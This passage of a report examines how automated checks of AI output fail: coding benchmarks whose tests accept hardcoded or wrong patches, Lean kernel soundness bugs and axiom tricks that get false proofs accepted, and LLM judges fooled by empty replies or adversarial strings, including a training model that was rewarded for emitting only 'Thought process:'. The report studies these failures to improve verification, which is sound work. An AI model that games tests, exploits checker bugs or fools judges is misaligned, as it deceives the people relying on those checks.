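| Claude Sonnet 4 | Patches that differ on inputs stated in the issue | 8.2% |
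| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the human fix | Patches that behave differently from the human fix | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the human fix | Patches that behave differently from the human fix | 57.8% |

The strict counts are easier to defend because a patch that differs from the human fix on some obscure input may be a legitimate alternative. But they are also more likely to miss real errors. The 49 tasks come from only two of the twelve projects, which is another reason not to apply these percentages to the whole benchmark.

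Rajan also attacked SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, and found hacks that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Some were blatant. One patch was supposed to rewrite queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option for untrusted arguments but rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

Attacks show what the tests allow, but agents trying to solve a task may rarely submit anything like this. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. This is a minimum because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two AI screens and a stricter AI review all agreed. In 542 of the patches, the program's results differed from the reference on a stated requirement. TestJack, a separate audit that used different models and rules, rejected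 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. These estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say how many accepted patches are wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

The same benchmarks also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

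In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a patch to match details of how the programmer wrote the original fix. For one task, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests check three because the developer had fixed all three at once.

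OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate is too high for the benchmark as a whole. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

Unfair tests can also favour models that have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks.

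OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken too. Many of the faults were again overly strict tests and missing requirements, but human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little. Gupta and Joshi say test suites fail mostly by accepting wrong programs, which seems too simple for benchmarks like these.

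Careful screening can reduce the problem. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a newer benchmark, screens its tests to make sure that any reasonable fix would pass. Four people then reviewed the tests for 50 of its bugs. All four approved the tests for 47 bugs, and three of the four approved them for the other three. The reviewers were checking whether the tests were too strict, so their approval doesn't show how many wrong patches would pass.

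Having a model write more tests can also improve a weak suite, but many of these tests reject correct work. Rajan asked a model for tests that would catch the wrong patches from the audit. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the original human fix. One test passed only if a function turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the opposite.

An LLM judge that read the tests missed many of these mistakes. In Rajan's first attempt, the judge reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 weak suites, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Running each test on the human fix first removes tests that reject it, but still leaves tests that are too weak to be useful. Among the tests that passed this check and that the judge then approved, 42 gave a clear result, and only 26 of those rejected the wrong patch they were meant to catch.

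Gupta and Joshi conclude that when tests written by models err, they mostly reject correct solutions. Their evidence is Rajan's audit, which covered only a handful of tasks and models from one family, so it is too early to treat their conclusion as a general rule. The audit better supports running generated tests on a known correct solution before relying on them.

New work usually lacks the correct solution that comes with a benchmark. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had weaker models review patches by stronger coding agents. Two of the six reviewers judged all 122 patches in the final trial correctly when given evidence from running the official tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is producing equally reliable checks without official tests.

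### When better tests are not enough

Missing test cases, unfair tests and misread logs are faults in the check that someone can repair. Repairs narrow the specification gap, but they can't close it if users also want something that the tests don't measure. Maintainers of a software project, for example, want code that other people can read and that follows the project's conventions.

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much this matters, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Whitfill, Wu and colleagues recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

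The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to accept it or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

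The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. To account for this variation in reviewers' decisions, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing patches being unacceptable. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The results were similar when METR also counted passing patches that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so objections to final details don't explain the gap.

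Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Better tests could catch many of the problems in the first two groups. The third is mostly a specification gap, and the models differed considerably on it. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. An agent's test score can therefore rise a lot while the number of patches a project would accept hardly changes.

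METR found few false rejections. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This looks much better than what OpenAI's audit found, but the sample is small, and OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a model kept failing.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after reviewers comment, and better prompting might have solved many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark, three projects and one way of running the agents. The reviews were not fully realistic, because maintainers lacked the automated checks that projects normally run and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favoured the agents.

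Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, so the gap seemed to be widening, though METR calls this weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was more than a year old by late 2026, and the gap may be quite different for current agents.

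Maintainers make mistakes too. They can see whether code is readable, but they can't tell whether it is faster unless someone times it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that coding agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had accepted. When measured on the main task each was meant to speed up, 18 patches delivered the improvement, but 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had achieved anything.

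## Proof checkers

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, unlike a test suite. *Proof assistants* are systems in which people or AI models write mathematics in a formal language and software checks every step. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 relies on a proof assistant called Lean.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean needs a *formal statement*, which expresses the theorem in Lean's language, and a *proof object*, which gives the full argument. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof object and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic and the result is exactly the formal statement.

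An example is the theorem that the square of an even number is even. A number n is even if it is twice some whole number, so the proof has to start from a whole number k with n = 2k and produce a whole number m with n² = 2m. The proof object gives m = 2k² and derives (2k)² = 2(2k²) from the rules of arithmetic. The kernel checks each step of this derivation. If the proof object gave m = k² instead, no valid derivation would exist and the kernel would reject the proof. Since k stands for any whole number, a single check covers every even number.

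Lean treats a statement as a *type* and its proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then a kind of *type checking*, which many programming languages use to catch mistakes such as multiplying a number by a word.

People usually write short commands called *tactics*, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean turns these into a proof object. A bug in a tactic, or a mistake by a language model that writes proofs, doesn't normally let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks the resulting proof object. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, contrast this with security testing. One checked proof shows that a statement is provable, however the proof was produced, whereas no number of failed attacks shows that a program is safe.

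An accepted proof is the strongest verdict an automated verifier can give, because the false acceptance rate for the formal statement is zero unless the checking software has a fault. Without false acceptances, they no longer limit the gains from repeated sampling. Users learn much less from a rejection, because a theorem can be true even if one attempt to prove it fails. Kang and Kim show that any system with a computable limit on its attempts will give up on infinitely many provable statements.

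Several major AI results of 2026 came with Lean proofs. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists new results on the Riemann zeta function from Anthropic in August. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, and Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude and released in November, is about 17.4 million lines long and would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break.

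The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, says that formal languages would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong AI proofs. But much AI mathematics still has no formal proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

An accepted proof can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't match what they meant, if other software interferes with the check, or if the proof checker's kernel has a bug.

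### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman looked for mismatches in five Lean benchmarks of AI theorem proving (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026). They ran automated checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. The software certified the fault in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradicted each other.

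These numbers aren't error rates. Some versions are copies or subsets of others, so the same fault can count more than once, and some uncertified warnings are false alarms. Automated checks also miss faults that only someone who understands the original problem would notice.

One common fault is a missing hypothesis. Suppose the original problem says that n/n = 1 for every positive whole number n. A translator declares n as a natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and forgets to add the hypothesis 0 < n. The formal statement then includes the claim that 0/0 = 1, which is false because Lean defines division by zero as 0. Adding 0 < n would make the statement true, but no model can prove it as written, so a benchmark that includes it will make every model look slightly worse.

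A similar omission can make a problem far too easy. One CombiBench problem involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence, the smallest shift that leaves it unchanged. An early formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but didn't exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so no sequence could satisfy this assumption. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a model could complete the proof without solving the problem.

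Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution to an equation, and even a perfect translation into Lean would preserve the mistake.

The same faults occur in research. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited a collaborative project that aims to find faster ways of multiplying very large integers. The project's platform marked five of the ten targets as proved. Three of these proofs established the full claim, but the other two covered only particular numerical cases. In a separate session on one of the open targets, an AI model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them brought the target closer to a proof. At one point, the model's formula for the seventh root of 12 came out as 1 because Lean treated the exponent 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0.

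To learn what a Lean proof establishes, a reader needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a strange intermediate theorem does no harm if the kernel accepts the complete proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check than its 17.4 million lines suggest, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year before the proof. Reviewers used software to confirm that the new theorem and all its definitions matched Mathlib's version, and ran independent checkers on the whole proof. Checking is harder when a model writes its own definitions for a problem nobody has formalised before. For example, OpenAI's October release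 included a formal version of a weaker result about the Riemann zeta function, but Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of formal proofs listed its own review status as unchecked.

Language models can help compare statements, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace human readers. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones.

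### Axioms, shortcuts and other software

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic comes with three standard axioms, but any file can add more. If a file adds the theorem itself as an axiom, the proof takes one line. Adding an axiom that contradicts the others is less obvious but just as bad, because it makes every statement provable.

Lean records which axioms each proof uses, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains, and a command prints the list. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an axiom. In the editor, a theorem can have the blue check marks of an accepted proof even if it relies on an earlier theorem with such a gap. The axiom list shows the gap, so it is a better guide than the check marks to whether a proof is complete.

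Compiler shortcuts can also lead Lean to accept invalid proofs. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean can instead run them as compiled code and add the result as an axiom. Users then have to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function that, for one extreme input, gave one result according to its logical definition and another when compiled. The company used this contradiction to write an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long and had blue check marks. The kernel wasn't at fault, and the axiom list showed the extra axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and resolved the rest within five days.

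Before version 4.20.0, a bug in a tactic could make Lean report success without the usual kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three claimed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, had benefited from this bug. They recommend excluding compiler shortcuts from benchmarks and using the strictest available checks when a model is rewarded for accepted proofs.

A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this to create notation and tactics, but a hostile author could use it to change how Lean interprets a theorem or to tamper with the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends different checks for honest and possibly malicious proofs, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. That seems sensible even for a model with no intention to cheat, since training could have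 taught it a trick that gets proofs accepted.

For these proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The user first writes a *challenge* file that contains the theorem without a proof. The AI system or other author then submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator does the following:

1. It processes the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the file's programs can do.
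2. It exports the proof as plain data, so that later checks don't run the author's code.
3. It confirms that the theorem and all the definitions it uses match those in the challenge.
4. It rejects any axiom that the user hasn't allowed.
5. It runs the proof through the kernel, and through other kernels if the user requests them.

Comparator can't correct a mistake in the challenge file, so somebody still has to read that file carefully. Comparator is also easy to fool if the challenge leaves a definition for the author to fill in. Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a blank, where the user expects the answer "true" or "false". Comparator would accept an author who fills the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and proves that it is equivalent to itself, so the documentation tells users to have a person or another verifier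 check anything that fills a blank.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In summer 2026, people working with AI models found several of these bugs in Lean.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it led to a new release of Lean on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and Comparator was not affected.

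Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof relied on a kernel bug.

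The bug involved *nested inductive types*, which define structures that contain others of the same kind, such as a tree with a list of smaller trees. The kernel simplifies these definitions before checking them, and this sometimes removed a part it hadn't yet checked. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. In their postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they produced a fix within an hour and describe the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

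*Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the Lean Language Reference's notes for the release with the fix, warned that this bug could get a false proof past Comparator. The recommended extra protection was nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a week-old version also accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version of nanoda fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

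The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for several more bugs, including another that could get past Comparator if users ran only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes the fixes.

| Fix released | Kind of fault | Effect on other checks |
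|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables | Comparator not affected |
| 28 July | Missing type check in nested definitions | Comparator affected; nanoda had a different bug |
| 10 August | Failure to recognise some types as possible propositions | Comparator affected if it ran only the official kernel |
| 21 August | Stored results made an equality check depend on earlier checks | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
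| 21 August | A term passed when the kernel should have rejected it as invalid | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime not affected |

A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger bugs like these. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, each of the three bugs that Selsam reported required deliberately constructed input. Normal Lean code also could not trigger the Collatz bug, because an earlier check would have caught the error. But an AI system under pressure to get proofs accepted might look for such bugs, and the summer's discoveries show that current models can help find them.

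The developers also added protection against bugs that nobody has found yet. The kernel now checks some rules that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking. It also limits the size of the numbers it will calculate. Official releases use a newer arithmetic library because older versions had bugs that could affect proofs.

Several independent kernels offer more protection than one, provided they don't share a mistake. By December, Lean came with five: the official kernel, nanoda, the partly verified lean4lean, and two formally verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron. Comparator's `--paranoid` option runs a proof through several of them. Lean (2026) also maintains a Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel and disagreements between kernels can reveal bugs.

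The summer's bugs show that this independence is incomplete. One of Selsam's false proofs passed both the official kernel and nanoda because they shared a fault, although the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug, however, because its code for nested types followed the official kernel's. A kernel that handles a difficult part of the logic in its own way is therefore more useful as a second check than one that copies the official method.

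### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton see these bugs as evidence for an argument they have made since 1979. In a paper with Alan Perlis that year, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. They think software can't replace this process because somebody has to check the software. To trust a Lean proof, a mathematician has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code isn't enough to trust the program if the compiler may be compromised.

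New proofs build on old ones, so a false theorem in a shared library would make every later result that uses it doubtful. If it contradicted another theorem in the library, every statement would become provable. AI systems are adding theorems far faster than people can read them, so a false one might go unnoticed for a long time.

Parts of this argument are weak. DeMillo and Lipton say that users must also trust the language model's reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of the reasoning that led to it. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but the developers' postmortem found two unrelated bugs. The fault Selsam found in both kernels would have been a better example of a shared blind spot. They report that OpenAI withdrew and revised several of its October manuscripts because of errors, but they don't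 say whether any of those manuscripts had passed Lean.

The best reply to the regress argument is that a kernel is much easier to audit than the proofs it checks. DeMillo and Lipton describe Lean's kernel as having thousands of lines of code, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has more than 17 million. Auditing the kernel also benefits every proof it checks, including old proofs that users can recheck after a repair. Different teams can write kernels in different programming languages, which reduces the risk that one faulty compiler affects them all. A false theorem would then have to get past every kernel that users run.

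Formal methods can also check the kernels. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, proved parts of it correct, and found a soundness bug in the process. Using Lean to verify a Lean kernel is somewhat circular, since a bug could in principle cause Lean to accept a false correctness proof. Checking that proof with other kernels makes this less likely.

Even the strictest check does not give absolute certainty. The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain, including that Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure and no bug affects all the kernels at once. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs.

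But human review has the same problem, as one of DeMillo and Lipton's own examples shows. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. Mathematicians accepted a proof, but V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. It took them about a century to agree on a definition that excluded such shapes. A formal proof would have required a precise definition from the start, although someone would still have had to notice if it was the wrong one.

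The regress argument therefore justifies continuing to test kernels and read statements, but not treating machine-checked theorems as unproved. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mistake would now have to be in the formal statement, which mathematicians wrote before the AI proof existed, or get past several separate checkers. DeMillo and Lipton also object that an unreadable proof teaches mathematicians very little. That may often be true, but it concerns a proof's usefulness, and a theorem can be proved before anyone understands why it holds.

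## Reward models and language models as judges

Many tasks people give AI systems have no answer key, test suite or formal statement to check the output against. Nobody can write a rule that decides whether a letter of complaint is persuasive or whether a summary leaves out something important. For these tasks, developers use learned verifiers, whose standards come from examples or instructions. Learned verifiers can judge almost any text, but their mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's because what they accept isn't specified in code.

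### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The training data consist of prompts, each with two replies and a record of which one a person preferred. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the *pairwise loss*

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

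where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the reply marked as better. The loss is small when the model gives that outcome a high probability.

| r(better) | r(worse) | Probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
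| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength of one minus the probability in the third column. This strength is 0.12 in the first row and 0.88 in the last, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training the most.

Only the difference between scores affects the reward model's training loss. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss as 3 and 1, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that a reply is good or even correct. A developer who wants to use the model to accept or reject replies has to choose a threshold, preferably using replies already known to be correct or incorrect.

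The scores also reflect how often people prefer a reply rather than how much better it is. If three in four people prefer one reply to another, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. A trivial slip that everybody notices can therefore lower a reply's score more than a serious error that most people miss.

For tasks with known answers, developers can train a verifier on individual replies labelled correct or incorrect. The verifier outputs a probability q that the reply is correct, and the usual loss is −log q for a correct reply and −log(1 − q) for an incorrect one.

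### Scoring steps and writing arguments

A verifier that gives one score to a whole solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step. Suppose it gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 of being correct. The developer can score the whole solution by taking the lowest probability, 0.30, or by multiplying all four to get about 0.25. Either way, the weak third step lowers the solution's score even if the final answer is right.

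Training such a model requires a label for every step. A common automatic method has a language model continue the solution from each step several times, and labels the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. These labels can be wrong, because the model may recover from a false step and still reach the right answer, or fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step. As V and colleagues explain, developers usually throw away everything after the first failed step, which wastes data. AutoCV avoids this by first training a verifier on final answers, then labeling a step as suspect if adding it to the solution sharply lowers the verifier's confidence.

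Human labels are not always reliable either. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, the set of 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

*Generative verifiers* write out an argument before giving a verdict. One might recalculate each line of a solution, note that the third line drops a minus sign, and end with "No". Developers can also use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its final word as a score. To train a generative verifier, they often have a stronger model write critiques and keep only those that lead to a correct result. V and colleagues report that verifiers with this kind of training often do better on reasoning benchmarks than language models that are only prompted.

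People can inspect the written argument, and writing it lets the verifier use more computation on a hard case. But the argument can be mistaken, and writing one doesn't always improve the verdict. In the tests of creative writing described earlier, only one of the three reward models that reasoned first did well.

A *rubric judge* checks a reply against separate criteria. If a user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, the rubric might give 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, give 2 for suggesting a pharmacist or doctor, and subtract 4 for recommending a dose anyway. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A reply that meets only the warning criterion gets 5 out of 7. Each decision is narrower than "Is this a good answer?", and a developer can see which criteria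 lowered the score.

### How learned verifiers err

Rules for checking mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while learned verifiers often accept wrong ones too, sometimes at high rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

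Reward models can instead accept few wrong answers but reject many right ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models on school word problems from GSM8K. They set aside a fifth of the training problems and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers, leaving 747 right and 747 wrong answers. One of the models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. They also tested a third reward model on programming tasks, with bugs added to correct programs.

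| Verifier | Task | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Precision if half are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 76% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programs) | 53% | 23.3% | 59% |

The last column gives precision, calculated with the formula from the first section. Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the others use different tasks and artificial mistakes. A changed number may contradict the reasoning around it, which could make it easier to spot than a mistake a model makes naturally. The rates for reward models also depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, AceMath-7B-RM would reject fewer correct answers and accept more wrong ones.

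Learned verifiers have a harder job when they have no reference. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* gives an extreme example.

In that 2026 paper, a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9 to 13% of the wrong ones, although nearly everything it flagged was wrong. In the same study, public test cases for programs caught 82 to 91% of failures. Gupta and Joshi also give figures for the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found in models that check answers without an answer key. The share of wrong answers these models caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. They rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

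### Approving replies with no content

Some judges accept a reply that contains no answer, even when they have the correct answer to compare it with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model in training began to produce only phrases like "Thought process:" and kept getting rewards.

They then tested a range of judges with ten such replies. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and one of these replies, and had to decide whether the reply matched the reference. None of the replies answered the question, so every acceptance was a mistake. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical.

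| Judge | Released | Average acceptance | Highest for one reply on one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | April 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The rates behind these averages varied widely between collections. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on a set of general questions but 28.2% on AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on AIME but 21.5% on GSM8K, whose problems are far easier.

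Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on real answers had an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1 with human verdicts. A judge can evidently be good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still fail on a reply that isn't a real answer.

Larger judges didn't always accept fewer empty replies. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest, but it was also a very poor judge. Acceptance rose for slightly larger models, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Large models may solve the problem themselves, compare their own result with the reference and accept the reply if the two match, largely regardless of what the reply contains. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero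 on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a collection of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and answers to many such questions can't be judged without seeing the question.

When the judge reasoned before each of five verdicts and the majority decided, the average fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Training on examples worked much better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their opening sentences and labelled them incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. The judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average, and its agreement with people on real answers was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

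This doesn't protect a judge against every meaningless reply. Li, Wu and Liu, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, searched for strings that would flip a particular judge's verdict. The strings they found raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit. More realistic strings worked 27.5 to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% of the time on those built from Qwen and Gemma.

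Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score resisted them well.

All the judges in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, and developers have known about these replies since July 2025, so current judges may accept far fewer of them. Still, testing a new judge with a blank reply and a few stock phrases is so easy that there is little reason to skip it.

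### Position, length, style and self-preference

Judges can also favour a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. Researchers usually detect such a bias by changing only one feature of a reply.

An answer's *position* is the easiest feature to change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then had language models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. These were close calls because the answers were similar, and position would matter less if one answer were clearly better. A simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

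*Length* is harder to study because a longer answer may contain more information. Zheng and colleagues controlled for this by taking answers with a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list. The longer version contained nothing new, but Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred it 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

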